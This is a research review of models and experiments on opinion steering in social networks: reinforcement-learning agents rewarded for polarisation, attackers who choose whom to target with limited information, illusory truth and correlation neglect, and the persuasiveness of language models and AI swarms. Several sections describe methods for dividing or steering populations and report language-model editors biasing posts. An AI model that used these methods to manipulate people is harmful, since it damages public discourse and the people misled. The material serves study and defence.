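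The users in both recommender studies are isolated from one another. *Modeling Control Agents in Social Media Networks Using Reinforcement Learning* (Zareer and Selmic, 2023) places learning agents inside a network. Its ordinary members have a private opinion and an expressed opinion, which can differ because of social pressure. At each step, members randomly speak or stay silent, and the neighbours of a silent member still see the last opinion that member expressed. Unlike in the Friedkin–Johnsen model, private opinions change as people listen to one another.

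The agent is a network member that always speaks, expressing one of five opinions from 0.1 to 0.9. It sees only its neighbours' expressed opinions and starts with no knowledge of the network. Zareer and Selmic generated Erdős–Rényi, preferential-attachment and two-community-style networks. They trained the agent for up to 500,000 runs with deep Q-learning, which uses a neural network to estimate Q-values. Early in training, the agent couldn't reach its goal within 30 steps. It learned to reach it much faster, but improved little after about 150,000 runs.

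In an example with four people, the agent could directly influence only two of the other three and had less influence than any of them. It still brought all three opinions close to its goal of 0.9, sometimes by briefly matching them. But the reward penalised the agent for every neighbour whose opinion differed from the goal, so it learned to shift people in one direction rather than to divide them.

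The two researchers later changed the goal and used reinforcement learning to maximise polarisation, according to The Link's *AI-fuelled polarization can amplify division, researchers and activists warn*. They found that bots could create division by picking out influential accounts and inserting targeted content. This Twitter study, mentioned earlier, is closer to this report's question than the four-person example because the agent both learns and is rewarded for dividing people.

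Rewarding an agent for persuasion can have different side effects in different populations. Siahkali and colleagues found this when they tested an agent that placed adverts, using several budgets and two populations that used different rules for choosing whom to listen to and how far to adjust. Opinions ran from 0 to 1, and their variance, a measure of division, started at about 0.083. In one population, quadrupling the budget raised the final mean from 0.81 to 0.93 and lowered the final variance from 0.013 to 0.009. In the other, it raised the mean from 0.61 to 0.66 and the variance from 0.043 to 0.047.

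Some related work trains agents to reduce polarisation or radicalisation instead. Chochlakis (2025), in *Using Recommendations to Reduce Opinion Polarization in Social Networks*, trained a recommender on small simulated networks that began as like-minded clusters. Users moved towards the opinions it showed them, following a rule that the recommender wasn't given. An agent that considered only immediate rewards succeeded less often than agents that also considered later ones. Berjawi, Fenza and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating radicalization in recommender systems by rewiring graph with deep reinforcement learning*, trained an agent to change the links between recommended items so that users don't become trapped in radical content.

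Success at reducing polarisation isn't good evidence that the same methods could increase it. When people average their opinions with those of others, contact between groups brings their opinions closer, so a depolarising agent only needs to create that contact. A dividing agent has to keep the groups apart or send them opposing messages faster than they can influence each other.

None of the studies described here combines a learned policy, Bayesian listeners and a reward for division. The 2019 study has only the Bayesian listeners. The models by Chen and Rácz and by Gaitonde and colleagues reward division, but their attackers calculate a single intervention and their listeners average opinions. Sparr's polarising agent learns, but it is rewarded for clicks on extreme posts, and its users don't follow Bayes' rule.

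A researcher could fill the gap by letting an agent send two classes of message in the 2019 simulation and rewarding it for each rise in variance. The right comparison would be a fixed source that sends one class to each of two communities. In the tram town, such a source would produce a variance of 0.040 if 10% of its extra messages leaked. A learning agent that cut the leakage to 5% would raise the variance to 0.051. Learning would probably help more where the communities are hard to identify or where messages cross between them easily.

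## Finding the limits of the agent's control

The agent that Nayak and colleagues tested knew every listener's belief, its carriers obeyed it, and its rivals never reacted to it. An agent without those advantages would have less control. Even with them, an agent can't move beliefs further than the update rule allows.

### Strong beliefs and fading gains

Under the counting rule, the hardest people to move are those who hear many messages and forget slowly, because they build up the strongest beliefs. With w = 1, the belief strength of a listener with f = 0.9 who hears one message per step levels off at 10, and a favourable message then moves her opinion 10% of the way towards 1. For a listener with f = 0.99 who hears four messages per step, belief strength levels off at 400, and the same message moves her opinion only 0.25% of the way.

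Hubs hear more messages than other people, so an agent that reaches them late gains little from each message. Everyone in the 2019 model forwards at most one message per step, however many friends they have, so hubs don't make up for that small gain by broadcasting.

High opinions also take more messages to maintain. Suppose a rival sends Maya one message against the tram at every step. The agent needs one favourable message per step to keep her at 0.5, three to keep her at 0.75, nine for 0.9 and 19 for 0.95.

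If the agent pushes Maya to 0.9 and everybody then goes silent, she stays at 0.9. But if she goes on hearing as many messages as before, now split equally between the two sides, her opinion after t steps is

0.5 + 0.4 × f^t

This assumes that her belief strength had already levelled off. Her trust weight makes no difference, because it scales the old and new evidence equally.

| Steps of balanced messages | f = 0.9 | f = 0.95 | f = 0.99 |
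|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| 25 | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.74 |

The gain fades at the same rate as a starting belief. At f = 0.99, half of it remains after about 69 steps.

A period of silence only postpones the loss. Suppose Maya has f = 0.95 and 40 units of evidence, then hears nothing for 50 steps. Her evidence shrinks to about 3 units, and a single pair of opposing messages moves her belief from 0.9 to 0.74. Straight after the campaign, the same shift would have taken ten pairs. The agent's old messages may still be circulating, but they can only move people who haven't seen them yet.

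The fading can divide people for a while. If everyone's belief is at 0.9 when the campaign stops, people with short memories return to neutral first. With forgetting factors spread evenly between 0.9 and 1, as in the 2019 study, the variance in beliefs rises from 0 to about 0.01 after 25 steps and later falls.

Under Martins's rule for choosing between two options, the gain wouldn't fade. A listener with a belief of 0.9 who hears both sides equally often stays at 0.9.

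Two extra runs would measure these limits in the 2019 simulation. In one, the agent would stop at step 50 while its rivals continued, and the researcher would record how fast its lead shrank. In the other, the agent would start only at step 50, after its rivals had built up people's evidence.

### Knowing the network but not the people

The central controller in the 2019 study needs information about both who is linked to whom and what each person thinks. A real campaigner might find out the links much more easily than the opinions.

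*Adversaries with Limited Information in the Friedkin–Johnsen Model* (Tu, Neumann and Gionis, 2023) examines how much less disagreement an attacker can cause if it knows only the network. In the model, each person has a private opinion and averages it with their neighbours' opinions. The attacker can change the private opinions of a fixed number of people to 1. Since it can't see anyone's opinion, it treats everyone as starting at 0, works out which people it should change to 1 to cause the most disagreement, and changes those people in the real population.

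The table gives the rise in disagreement for the best method of each kind. The last column is for an attacker that picks people at random.

| Network | Share of people changed | Standard deviation of private opinions | Full knowledge | Network only | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, 548 people | 10% | 0.08 | 447% | 465% | 216% |
| Reddit, 556 people | 10% | 0.04 | 4,858% | 4,857% | 1,458% |
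| Twitter, 3,999 people | 1% | 0.30 | 7.4% | 5.3% | −0.1% |
| Twitter, 4,999 people | 1% | 0.08 | 334% | 315% | 52% |
| Twitter, 21,999 people | 1% | 0.14 | 86% | 84% | 22% |

The attacker with full knowledge did at most 1.4 times as well as the one that knew only the network. It can do worse, as it did on the smallest network, because neither attacker uses an exact search. When the goal was polarisation instead of disagreement, the largest ratio on the bigger networks was similar, at about 1.45. The gap tended to be wider where private opinions varied more. The percentages for Reddit are huge partly because there was so little disagreement to begin with.

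Picking the people with the most links did badly, and on most of the larger networks it slightly reduced disagreement. Someone with 100 links of strength 1 gives her private opinion only 1/101 of the weight, so changing that opinion has very little effect.

Tu and colleagues also proved that an attacker that knows only the network achieves at least a fixed fraction of the best possible result, provided that initial opinions are close together and some technical conditions hold. This guarantee is weak. Their approximate formula guarantees an attacker that changes 10% of the population only about 0.5% of the best result, so the evidence that such attackers are effective comes from the simulations. They also proved that finding the best set of people to target for maximising disagreement is NP-hard, so even an attacker with full knowledge has no known method that does this quickly for every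 large network.

The attacker does need to know roughly where most people's opinions lie. If nearly everyone is already close to 1, changing more people's opinions to 1 creates little disagreement. Tu and colleagues found that their methods did much worse when the average private opinion was 0.8 or more. In two of the Twitter networks the average was at least 0.85, so they reversed the scale before running the attack.

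These results don't carry over directly to the 2019 agent. In the averaging model, the network alone determines how far a change in one private opinion spreads, but under the counting rule, the effect of a message also depends on the listener's belief strength, forgetting factor and trust weight. If ADMO had access to the network but had to use the same values for everyone, it would calculate the same gain for all of a carrier's friends, and on a preferential-attachment network it would choose among them at random. It would need a different method, such as keeping its own record of who had already received its messages.

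A researcher could test this by first giving the agent only the network and that record, then adding true opinions, belief strengths and trust weights one at a time. The improvement at each stage would show how much each kind of information helps the agent.

### Reaching only a few people at a time

In *Controllability of Network Opinion in Erdős-Rényi Graphs Using Sparse Control Inputs*, Joseph, Nettasinghe and colleagues (2020) studied an agent that can influence only a few people at each step. People average their neighbours' opinions, and after each round the agent can add any amount to the opinions of up to s people. The network is controllable if the agent can bring the population to any chosen set of opinions in a finite number of steps.

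Averaging can make this impossible by erasing differences between people. Suppose Maya, Tom and Omar all listen only to Priya. After each step, all three hold the opinion Priya held before it. To leave them with three different opinions, the agent has to push at least two of them in the final step, so with s = 1 it can't succeed however long it runs.

An agent with no limit on whom it influences can almost surely steer an Erdős–Rényi network to any set of opinions. For an agent with a limit, Joseph and colleagues proved a lower bound on the probability of control. The bound rises with s and with the size of the network, and control becomes almost certain as the network grows toward infinity. This holds even under further restrictions, such as when a candidate can visit only one region at a time.

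The lower bound is small for very sparse networks, where many people have few or no contacts. It is also small for very dense networks, but this doesn't prove that control is unlikely there. If everybody listens equally to everybody else, for example, differences between people shrink at each step without vanishing, and an agent that can push any one person per step can still reach every set of opinions.

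A small reach may matter more than this suggests, because in the model the agent can push as hard as it likes and opinions can take any value. If opinions were limited to a scale from 0 to 1, the necessary push might be impossible. Controlling every opinion may also take too long. An agent that influences two people per step needs at least 500 steps to set 1,000 opinions independently, while the 2019 runs lasted 100 steps. The 2019 agent has an easier task, because it directs hundreds of carriers and doesn't need to hit an exact target.

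In a simulation of the counting rule, the researcher could cap the number of carriers the agent directs at each step, for example at 0, 10 and 100, and let the others choose recipients at random. Comparing the mean and variance of beliefs across the caps would show whether the agent must direct more carriers to divide people than to persuade them.

### When several people manipulate at once

In Jalan and Papachristou's model, two opposed manipulators can cancel out each other's effect on the average opinion but not on how divided the population is. The manipulators are strategic users who pretend to hold private opinions that they don't have. Each wants to settle close to her true opinion and wants her neighbours to agree with her. At a Nash equilibrium, no strategic user can do better by changing only her own pretence.

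Suppose Maya's true opinion is 0 and Tom's is 1, their link has strength 1, and each gives the two aims equal weight. Solving the equilibrium equations gives the following results.

| Who pretends | Maya settles at | Tom settles at | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.028 |
| Maya only | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.040 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.063 |

When Tom also pretends, he cancels Maya's effect on the mean but increases the variance. Maya acts as if her private opinion were −0.25, and Tom acts as if his were 1.25. Maya gains slightly if only she pretends, but if both pretend, both are worse off than if they had been honest.

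Jalan and Papachristou found that strategic behaviour by the most central 1% of users on real networks could change the outcome by several orders of magnitude. Adding more strategic users sometimes reduced disagreement because they counterbalanced one another, but competition often increased it. Manipulation generally had less effect when people gave more weight to their own opinions.

Under the counting rule, the result depends on whether the rivals reach the same people. If two agents have equal output, their effects cancel when everyone hears both equally, but they divide the tram town when each reaches only its own half. The 2019 simulation could test the cases in between by varying the overlap between two opposed agents' audiences from 0% to 100%.

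Jalan and Papachristou also propose a way for a platform to detect manipulation. The platform calculates the private opinions that would produce people's expressed opinions, then tests whether their mean differs from the historical mean. The test made no errors in simulations on the Twitter and Reddit data, but it was given the exact network and the correct historical mean. It would also miss some balanced attacks. For example, Maya and Tom's pretended opinions average 0.5, as their true ones do, so a test of the mean wouldn't detect the pretence.

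A second method identifies individual manipulators by comparing each person's apparent private opinion with the opinion that her community or other characteristics predict. It works only if manipulators are few. With two communities, the proof covers cases with fewer than one manipulator for every 17 members of the larger community.

### Defenders who plan ahead

*Opinion Control under Adversarial Network Perturbation* (Li, Chen and Zhao, 2023) models a Stackelberg game, in which a defender moves first and an adversary responds. The defender spends a limited budget to lower people's private support for a harmful view. The adversary then chooses a few accounts and shows their opinions to people who don't normally hear from them. People again combine a private opinion with their contacts' opinions.

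If the new contacts have little weight, each one changes the total opinion by approximately

p × c × (attacking account's opinion − average opinion of the target's usual contacts)

Here p is the weight of the new contact, and c measures how far a change in the target spreads through the network, which is larger for less stubborn people. Suppose an attacking account has an opinion of 0.9. If Maya's contacts average 0.3, the term in brackets is 0.6 and the attack helps the adversary. If they average 0.95, the term is −0.05 and the attack lowers support. Saturation therefore limits this adversary too, although the model doesn't give people a belief strength.

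The adversary does best with the accounts that already express the most extreme opinions, so it can find a good attack quickly. The defender can use this to predict the attack. Li and colleagues give an algorithm that repeatedly calculates the adversary's best response and adjusts the defender's spending. They prove that it converges to the best defence for the approximate problem. The approximation matched their simulations of attacks on real networks, including the 4,039-person Facebook network from the 2019 study. But the best defence within a budget may still leave support higher than it was before the attack.

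This game is about a one-sided shift. The closest example of a defender against division is the planner in *PACIFIER*, which reduces polarisation by making selected people neutral. One version neutralises their private opinions, and another holds the opinions they express at neutral. When the planner controlled expressed opinions on the 15 Twitter networks, its polarisation score over the run was on average 21.1% better than that of a rule that chose people by PageRank. For private opinions, an existing analytical method did 7.4% better than the planner on the ten networks where the two could be compared.

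The planner chooses its whole sequence of people at the start and never checks how opinions have changed. In simulations on small artificial networks, it did only 0.21% worse on average than a version that did check. But nobody was working against the planner in these simulations, so checking revealed little. Against an agent that kept sending messages, a fixed plan could soon become outdated. The planner also needs to know everyone's initial opinion and requires a population already divided into two camps.

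The planner's score is the average squared distance from neutral, which can't distinguish a united population from a divided one any more than extremity can. To test the planner against an agent that tries to divide the population, the researcher could run the simulation with the agent alone, the planner alone, both and neither, then check whether the variance with both falls back to the variance with neither.

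### Listeners who learn to be careful

In the models so far, people follow a fixed rule no matter how often somebody misleads them. In *Fake News in Social Networks*, Aymanns, Foerster and Georg (2017) instead trained ten simulated people with deep Q-learning. Each person gets a private, noisy clue about whether a claim is true. At each of 20 steps, they endorse or oppose the claim, then see what their neighbours chose. They earn a reward for endorsing a true claim or opposing a false one.

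At the chosen noise level, a person relying on her own clue would be right 69% of the time, while ten people who pooled their clues perfectly would be right 94% of the time. An adversary then biased one person's clue strongly away from the truth. If the group had not trained with an adversary, the share of correct choices fell by 7 to 20 percentage points on a preferential-attachment network, depending on who the target was. On a star network, where everyone else is linked only to a central person, it fell by 10 to 40 points.

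When Aymanns and colleagues trained people with the adversary present, the loss was between 0 and 12 points. People learned to be more careful about their neighbours' choices, and probably also gave less weight to their own private clues. Information helped the adversary here, unlike in many of the averaging simulations. Among people who hadn't trained against it, choosing someone with a weak private clue did roughly twice as much damage as choosing at random.

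The adversary in this model doesn't learn, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if both sides learned to counter each other. The model also has only ten people. *Modelling Opinion Dynamics at Scale with Deep MARL* (Seier, Kaplowitz and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to 1,000 people, using multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), in which many programs learn at once. The simulated people can guess that a claim is true, guess that it is false, or abstain. They earn rewards partly for being right and partly for agreeing with their neighbours. A right guess earns 0.1 and a wrong one loses 0.2, so a person who cares only about the truth should guess only when she is more than two-thirds sure.

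The simulations used a Bluesky network of 1,000 people interested in machine learning, a Twitter network of 475 accounts from the US Congress, and a network of 37 Hadza hunter-gatherers in Tanzania. On Bluesky, the simulated pattern of who paid attention to whom best matched real data on likes when agreement made up 80% of the reward. At that level of conformity, the two social media populations were much less accurate than populations rewarded more for truth. Accuracy fell sharply when truth's share of the reward dropped below about 30% on the Bluesky network and 45% on the Congress network.

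Seier and colleagues suggest that people without a private clue guess immediately to fit in, and that in a large network these uninformed guesses obscure the informed ones. Among the Hadza, some conformity helped partway through a run because it encouraged uncertain people to guess instead of abstaining.

Many people guessed the opposite of what they believed in order to agree with their neighbours, and the Congress network sometimes split into camps, even though no adversary took part. Learning may therefore help a population resist an agent if people learn to be right, but if they learn to fit in, an opinion with an early lead could spread without changing what many people believe. The 2019 model can't show this difference because its listeners forward messages according to their true opinions.

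The match with Bluesky is in attention rather than beliefs, and the model reproduced the equivalent pattern in Congress poorly. The model also leaves out recommendation systems and differences in what people want. The 80% figure is therefore weak evidence about how much real people conform.

A researcher could test whether listeners can learn to counter a steering agent by training the two in turn, holding one fixed while the other adapts. If the agent's advantage shrank with each round, the 2019 result would depend on listeners who never learn. The simulation should record private beliefs as well as expressed opinions, since the agent might change only what people say.

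### Which limits would survive a different rule

| Limit | Support | Dependence on the update rule |
|---|---|---|
| Strong beliefs barely move | Exact under the counting rule | In the averaging models, stubbornness takes the place of belief strength |
| Gains fade when both sides are equally loud | Exact under the counting rule | Disappears under Martins's rule |
| Influencing few people per step can prevent exact control | Proved for averaging, with pushes of any size | Not known for the counting rule |
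| The best people to target are hard to find | Proved for disagreement in the averaging model with private opinions | Not known for the counting rule |
| Ignorance of opinions costs the attacker little | Mostly simulated, with a weak proved guarantee | Probably costs more when belief strengths and trust weights vary |
| Opposed manipulators can increase division | Exact in the two-person example, simulated on real networks | Under the counting rule, depends on whether they reach the same people |
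| Listeners can learn to resist | Simulated with ten people and an adversary that doesn't learn | Requires a rule that changes with experience |

The most certain of these limits on the 2019 agent is that its gains fade, provided that people really do forget old evidence and keep hearing both sides.

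## Checking the model against people and language models

Whether an agent's gains would fade among real people depends on how people treat repeated messages, messages with a common origin and old messages. Psychologists and economists have tested how people respond to all three, though rarely with this model in mind.

### Hearing the same claim again

In the 2019 model, a second copy of a message never changes a listener's opinion, but people tend to rate a statement as truer if they have seen it before, even if nobody has given them a reason to believe it. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect.

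Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, measured how much truer statements seem as they are repeated more often. They showed Americans obscure but plausible trivia, such as how long giraffes are pregnant, and asked only how interesting each item was. Some statements appeared once and others many times. A week later, the participants rated the truth of these statements and some new ones from 1 to 6. The two experiments had 51 and 57 participants.

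| Earlier showings | Mean truth rating, first experiment | Mean truth rating, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.76 | 3.64 |
| 1 | 4.27 | 4.26 |
| 3 | 4.51 | – |
| 5 | 4.49 | – |
| 7 | 4.49 | – |
| 9 | 4.69 | 4.78 |
| 18 | – | 4.72 |
| 27 | – | 4.87 |

Participants' ratings rose most at their second encounter with a statement, which they had first seen the week before. Going from 9 showings to 18 or 27 made no statistically significant difference.

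So the 2019 model is wrong to ignore duplicates, but counting every copy in full would be a bigger mistake. If we rescale the ratings to run from 0 to 1 and treat them as opinions, one showing in the second experiment raised the average from 0.53 to 0.65. After 27 showings it was 0.77, about what three messages counted in full would produce. It would have reached 0.96 if every copy had counted as much as the first, and stayed at 0.65 if further copies had counted for nothing.

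The effect is reliable but small. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After correcting for the tendency of small studies to report larger effects, it found repetition raised truth ratings by 0.37 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, a repeated statement would get a higher rating than a comparable new one about 60% of the time.

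The effect of repetition also depends on what people are doing when they first see a statement. Ye and colleagues conclude that asking people to judge its truth then may considerably reduce the later influence of repetition. *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust* reports no effect when people process statements for accuracy. People scrolling through a feed are probably more like Hassan and Barber's participants, who were only thinking about whether the trivia was interesting.

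However, a campaign differs from a list of trivia because people can tell that somebody wants to persuade them. Hassan and Barber describe an experiment by Koch and Zerback, who repeated a claim about microcredit up to seven times within a newspaper interview. Repetition directly made the claim more believable, but it also made readers trust the speaker less and suspect an attempt at persuasion, which lowered their belief. A fixed trust weight can't represent this loss of trust, but the rule in which listeners judge each speaker's honesty comes closer.

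### Several reports from one source

Listeners in the 2019 model count every new message in full, even when many come from the same organisation. Experiments on correlation neglect, the habit of treating connected reports as independent, give this assumption some support.

Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, paid participants to estimate how many items an imaginary container held. Four computers each produced an independent, noisy estimate. One group saw all four estimates. The other group saw computer A's estimate and reports from three intermediaries, each of which averaged computer A's estimate with one other computer's.

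In one round, the computers' estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0, so the second group saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6. Since the participants knew how the intermediaries worked, they could recover the original numbers. For example, if 10.5 is the average of 12 and another estimate, the other estimate must be 9. The best answer for both groups was 7.75, the mean of the four original estimates. A participant who treated the reports as the original estimates would average them and answer 9.9, which is too high because computer A's estimate of 12 affects all four reports.

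Enke and Zimmermann scored each participant from 0, for somebody who fully corrected for the overlap, to 1, for somebody who ignored it. The median was 0.68 among the 47 people who saw overlapping reports and 0.05 among the 47 who saw the original estimates. In the example, a score of 0.68 corresponds to an answer of about 9.2. With higher payments for accuracy, the median was similar, at 0.65. In a simpler version of the task, the median fell to 0, although scores still varied widely.

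An earlier version of the paper also reports a more natural test, in which participants read two newspaper articles with related forecasts of German economic growth. They again gave too much weight to the overlapping information.

The simpler version suggests that people can allow for a common source when the connection is easy to work out. On a social network the connection is usually hard to work out, because nobody tells Maya which of her friends read the same post. The counting rule is therefore a reasonable approximation for a campaign that hides its origin. It is less suitable for one organisation posting 200 messages under its own name, which is closer to what a source does in the 2019 model.

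Correlation neglect also limits what people gain from having more contacts. In *An Experiment on Network Density and Sequential Learning* (2019), extra links made guesses more accurate when the extra observations did not rely on the same social information. Friends in a tightly knit circle often rely on the same information. Under the counting rule, each friend still adds to a listener's belief strength, even if he knows nothing the others don't.

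### Bayesians and averagers

In *Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks* (2020), Chandrasekhar, Larreguy and Xandri tested how people learn from one another over several rounds. Each participant received a private clue about which of two possibilities was true and made a guess. In each later round, participants saw their network neighbours' previous guesses and guessed again.

Chandrasekhar and colleagues then estimated how many people were Bayesians and how many were averagers. A Bayesian works out what the guesses reveal, allowing for the chance that some neighbours reason less carefully. An averager adopts the majority guess from the previous round. An estimated 10% of 665 people in Indian villages were Bayesians, compared with 50% of 350 students at a Mexican university.

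The difference between averagers and Bayesians matters most in close-knit groups. Suppose Maya and three friends all know one another, and each also knows one outsider. All four friends start with the wrong answer, so each sees three wrong guesses from friends and at most one right guess from an outsider. If they are averagers, they never change their minds, however well informed the rest of the town is. A population of averagers can therefore stay divided without any source or learning agent. A Bayesian would realise that her friends' later guesses mostly repeat what she already knows, and that an outsider who keeps disagreeing may have good evidence.

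Listeners in the 2019 model fit neither description. Like averagers, they don't ask why somebody sent a message. But they never count the same message twice, while an averager responds to a neighbour's unchanged guess in every round. The 2019 model probably overestimates how well most of the villagers and about half the students spot repetition. Because the two groups differ so much, researchers shouldn't apply the proportion from one population to another.

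The method is limited because it sorts everybody into two types, so it would have to assign anyone who followed the counting rule to one of them. The puzzle also had a right answer and no political meaning, so it can't show how people update when they have a side to defend.

### Conversations with a persuasive AI

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) directly tested how well 19 language models could persuade people on 707 political issues, in three experiments with 76,977 people. A short conversation with a leading model moved people's agreement with a political statement by roughly ten points on a 100-point scale. Training a model to persuade increased its effect by up to 51%, and changing its instructions increased it by up to 27%. Tailoring the argument to the individual added little. The changes that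 made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, had language models argue for a candidate before real elections. A model that supported Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points out of 100 towards her. In Canada and Poland, the models moved opposition voters by about ten points.

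In these trials, people moved towards the side the program argued for, even when they had started out opposed to it. This fits the counting rule, under which a message never pushes a listener away. It counts against the backfire effect that Kasirzadeh and Evans built into their simulated users, at least for polite conversations. If each side's program talked mainly to the other side's voters, the two groups would move closer together.

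Results on how long the effects last are mixed. Hackenburg and colleagues found that roughly two-fifths of the initial effect remained after a month. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had 2,190 participants each talk to a language model about a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief in it fell by about 20% on average, and this effect did not fade over two months.

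Under the counting rule, an opinion fades only if new messages contradict it. Suppose people hear balanced messages once a day after a ten-point gain. For four points to remain after 30 days, the forgetting factor must be about 0.97, which is within the range of 0.9 to 1 used in the 2019 paper. This is only a rough comparison, because the paper doesn't say that a step lasts a day. People might also drift back to their old views without hearing any opposing messages, as in the version by Akbar and colleagues. *The Trajectory of Truth* describes a similar expectation, that repeated statements will feel less familiar and become harder to process over time. A trial could distinguish the two explanations by recording what participants read during the month.

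These trials measured the effect on people who had agreed to a conversation and were paying attention. They didn't test whether the effect spreads to those people's friends, and the 2019 agent gets most of its advantage from that spread.

### Changing what people see

Experiments on social media feeds come closer to the 2019 agent, which controls who receives a message but not what it says. *Like-Minded Sources on Facebook Are Prevalent but Not Polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports a three-month experiment with 23,377 participants around the 2020 US election. The experiment reduced content from like-minded sources by about a third for a large group of users. This had no detectable effect on eight measures of political attitudes, including ideological extremity and feelings about the other party.

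This result fits poorly with the counting rule, which predicts that a lasting change in the mix of messages will change opinions. With f = 0.95 and one message a day, a listener would move 99% of the way to her new message share within 90 days. Facebook is only part of what people read and hear, so their overall mix changed by less than a third. Even so, the result suggests that many adults' political opinions have an anchor that the 2019 listeners lack.

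Another experiment did change opinions, but in one direction. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm*, assigned nearly 5,000 American users of X to a chronological or an algorithmic feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one made opinions on several issues more conservative, but didn't significantly change how people felt about the opposing party. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect, apparently because users kept following the conservative activists they had discovered through the algorithm. The 2019 model has a fixed network, so it wouldn't capture this kind of lasting effect.

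The clearest evidence that a feed can affect division concerns hostility. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) moved hostile political posts up or down in the feeds of 1,256 X users for ten days during the 2024 US campaign (*Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization*). Users felt about two points colder towards the other party on a 100-point scale when the posts moved up, and about two points warmer when they moved down. The 2019 model can't represent such hostility, so its agent couldn't learn to exploit it.

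### How dangerous AI-run campaigns are

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, argue that AI could make influence campaigns far more effective. They define a swarm as a group of AI-controlled accounts that keep stable identities, coordinate with little human supervision and adapt to people's reactions. A swarm could learn from its results much faster than a human team, so it resembles the learning agent more closely than earlier bots did.

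Schroeder and colleagues are mainly concerned about false consensus. People judge what is normal or true partly by what others seem to think, and a swarm could look like many independent people who agree. The experiments on correlation neglect make this plausible, since people failed to allow for a common source even when the experimenters had told them about it. A false consensus would shift beliefs in one direction. Schroeder and colleagues also expect swarms to give different communities different versions of events, which could keep the communities apart and produce division.

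Schroeder and colleagues say these harms depend on how platforms and institutions respond. They also acknowledge that the Russian Internet Research Agency's 2016 operation on Twitter achieved little. 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. But Schroeder and colleagues argue that the operation also aimed to spread distrust, and that it depended on human staff, who are slow and expensive.

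Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) make the opposing case in *Misinformation Reloaded?*, arguing that the supply of false content already exceeds demand, so producing more of it cheaply will change little. Most people see little misinformation, and those who see a lot tend to seek it out. They also doubt that better-written or personalised falsehoods would be much more persuasive than existing ones. Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that tailoring added little supports their doubt about personalisation.

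The two sides disagree mostly about reach. If a conversation moves somebody by ten points but only 1% of the population has one, the average opinion moves by 0.1 points. The persuasion trials measure how far a conversation moves someone, and the 2016 operation suggests that the share of people reached can be very small. A swarm would matter much more if it could hold the attention of people who weren't looking for it, or if those people passed its views on. Neither the trials nor the 2016 figures settle whether this could happen.

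AI may also shift opinion without anybody running a campaign. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, asked nine language models to draft or improve social media posts on 13 contested topics while preserving the writer's meaning. The edits shifted the posts' stance in consistent directions. Gemma 3 12B, for example, made the posts it improved more favourable to every topic except atheism.

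Tsirtsis and colleagues then put such an editor between the members of a simulated network, using a version of the Friedkin–Johnsen model. Suppose everyone's private opinion is 0.5 and has a weight of 0.2, and the editor moves every post a tenth of the way towards 0.8. One edit changes a neutral post only from 0.50 to 0.53. But people respond to the edited posts, and the editor then changes their replies too, so opinions settle at 0.59. Everyone moves in the same direction, as in the X experiment. Researchers have measured the writing bias in language models, but so far they have only simulated its effect on a population.

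### Whether language models react to repetition as people do

A researcher can test a campaign more cheaply by having language models play the users, but the test is useful only if the models respond to messages roughly as people do.

Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026), in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, tested whether repeating a statement changes how language models rate it. They asked four models to act as social media users and showed them five feeds of four posts each. One statement appeared in every feed. The models then rated that statement and three new ones from 1 to 7, either for truth or for importance, interest or sentiment. The experiment produced 336,000 ratings of 100 statements.

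| Model | Change in truth rating after repetition | Change in importance rating |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | +0.98 | +0.61 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +1.01 | +1.18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.10 | −0.15 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 (not significant) | 0.00 (not significant) |

Hassan and Barber's participants gave higher truth ratings to statements they had seen five times than to new ones. The difference was 0.73 points on a six-point scale, or 15% of the scale's range. The equivalent figures are 16% for Gemma, 17% for Qwen and under 2% for Llama. But Qwen's importance ratings rose even more than its truth ratings, so it seems to have rated familiar statements higher whatever it was asked to rate. Only Gemma showed a large effect that was strongest for truth.

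A researcher who simulated a repetitive campaign with Gemma could therefore conclude that it works, while one who simulated the same population with GPT-5-nano could conclude that it doesn't. The other posts in the feed also affected the ratings. Differences between feeds accounted for about 25% of the variation, as much as differences between the statements.

Language models sometimes follow a Bayesian rule quite closely. In *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems*, Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues (2026) derived a rule that updates both a listener's opinion and her trust in the speaker, as Pallavicini and colleagues' rule does. To test it, they gave a language model records about invented subjects and then the conclusion of an analyst with a known track record. The model's opinion moved in the predicted direction in 94.7% of 550 measurements. In a separate experiment,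 its trust did so in 86.0% of 712.

This contradicts the fixed trust weights of the 2019 model. Caticha and colleagues also found that simulated populations following their rule could polarise without bias for or against a group. A language model's skill at weighing an analyst's record is not evidence that voters judge a neighbour's post the same way.

### A few manipulators among simulated users

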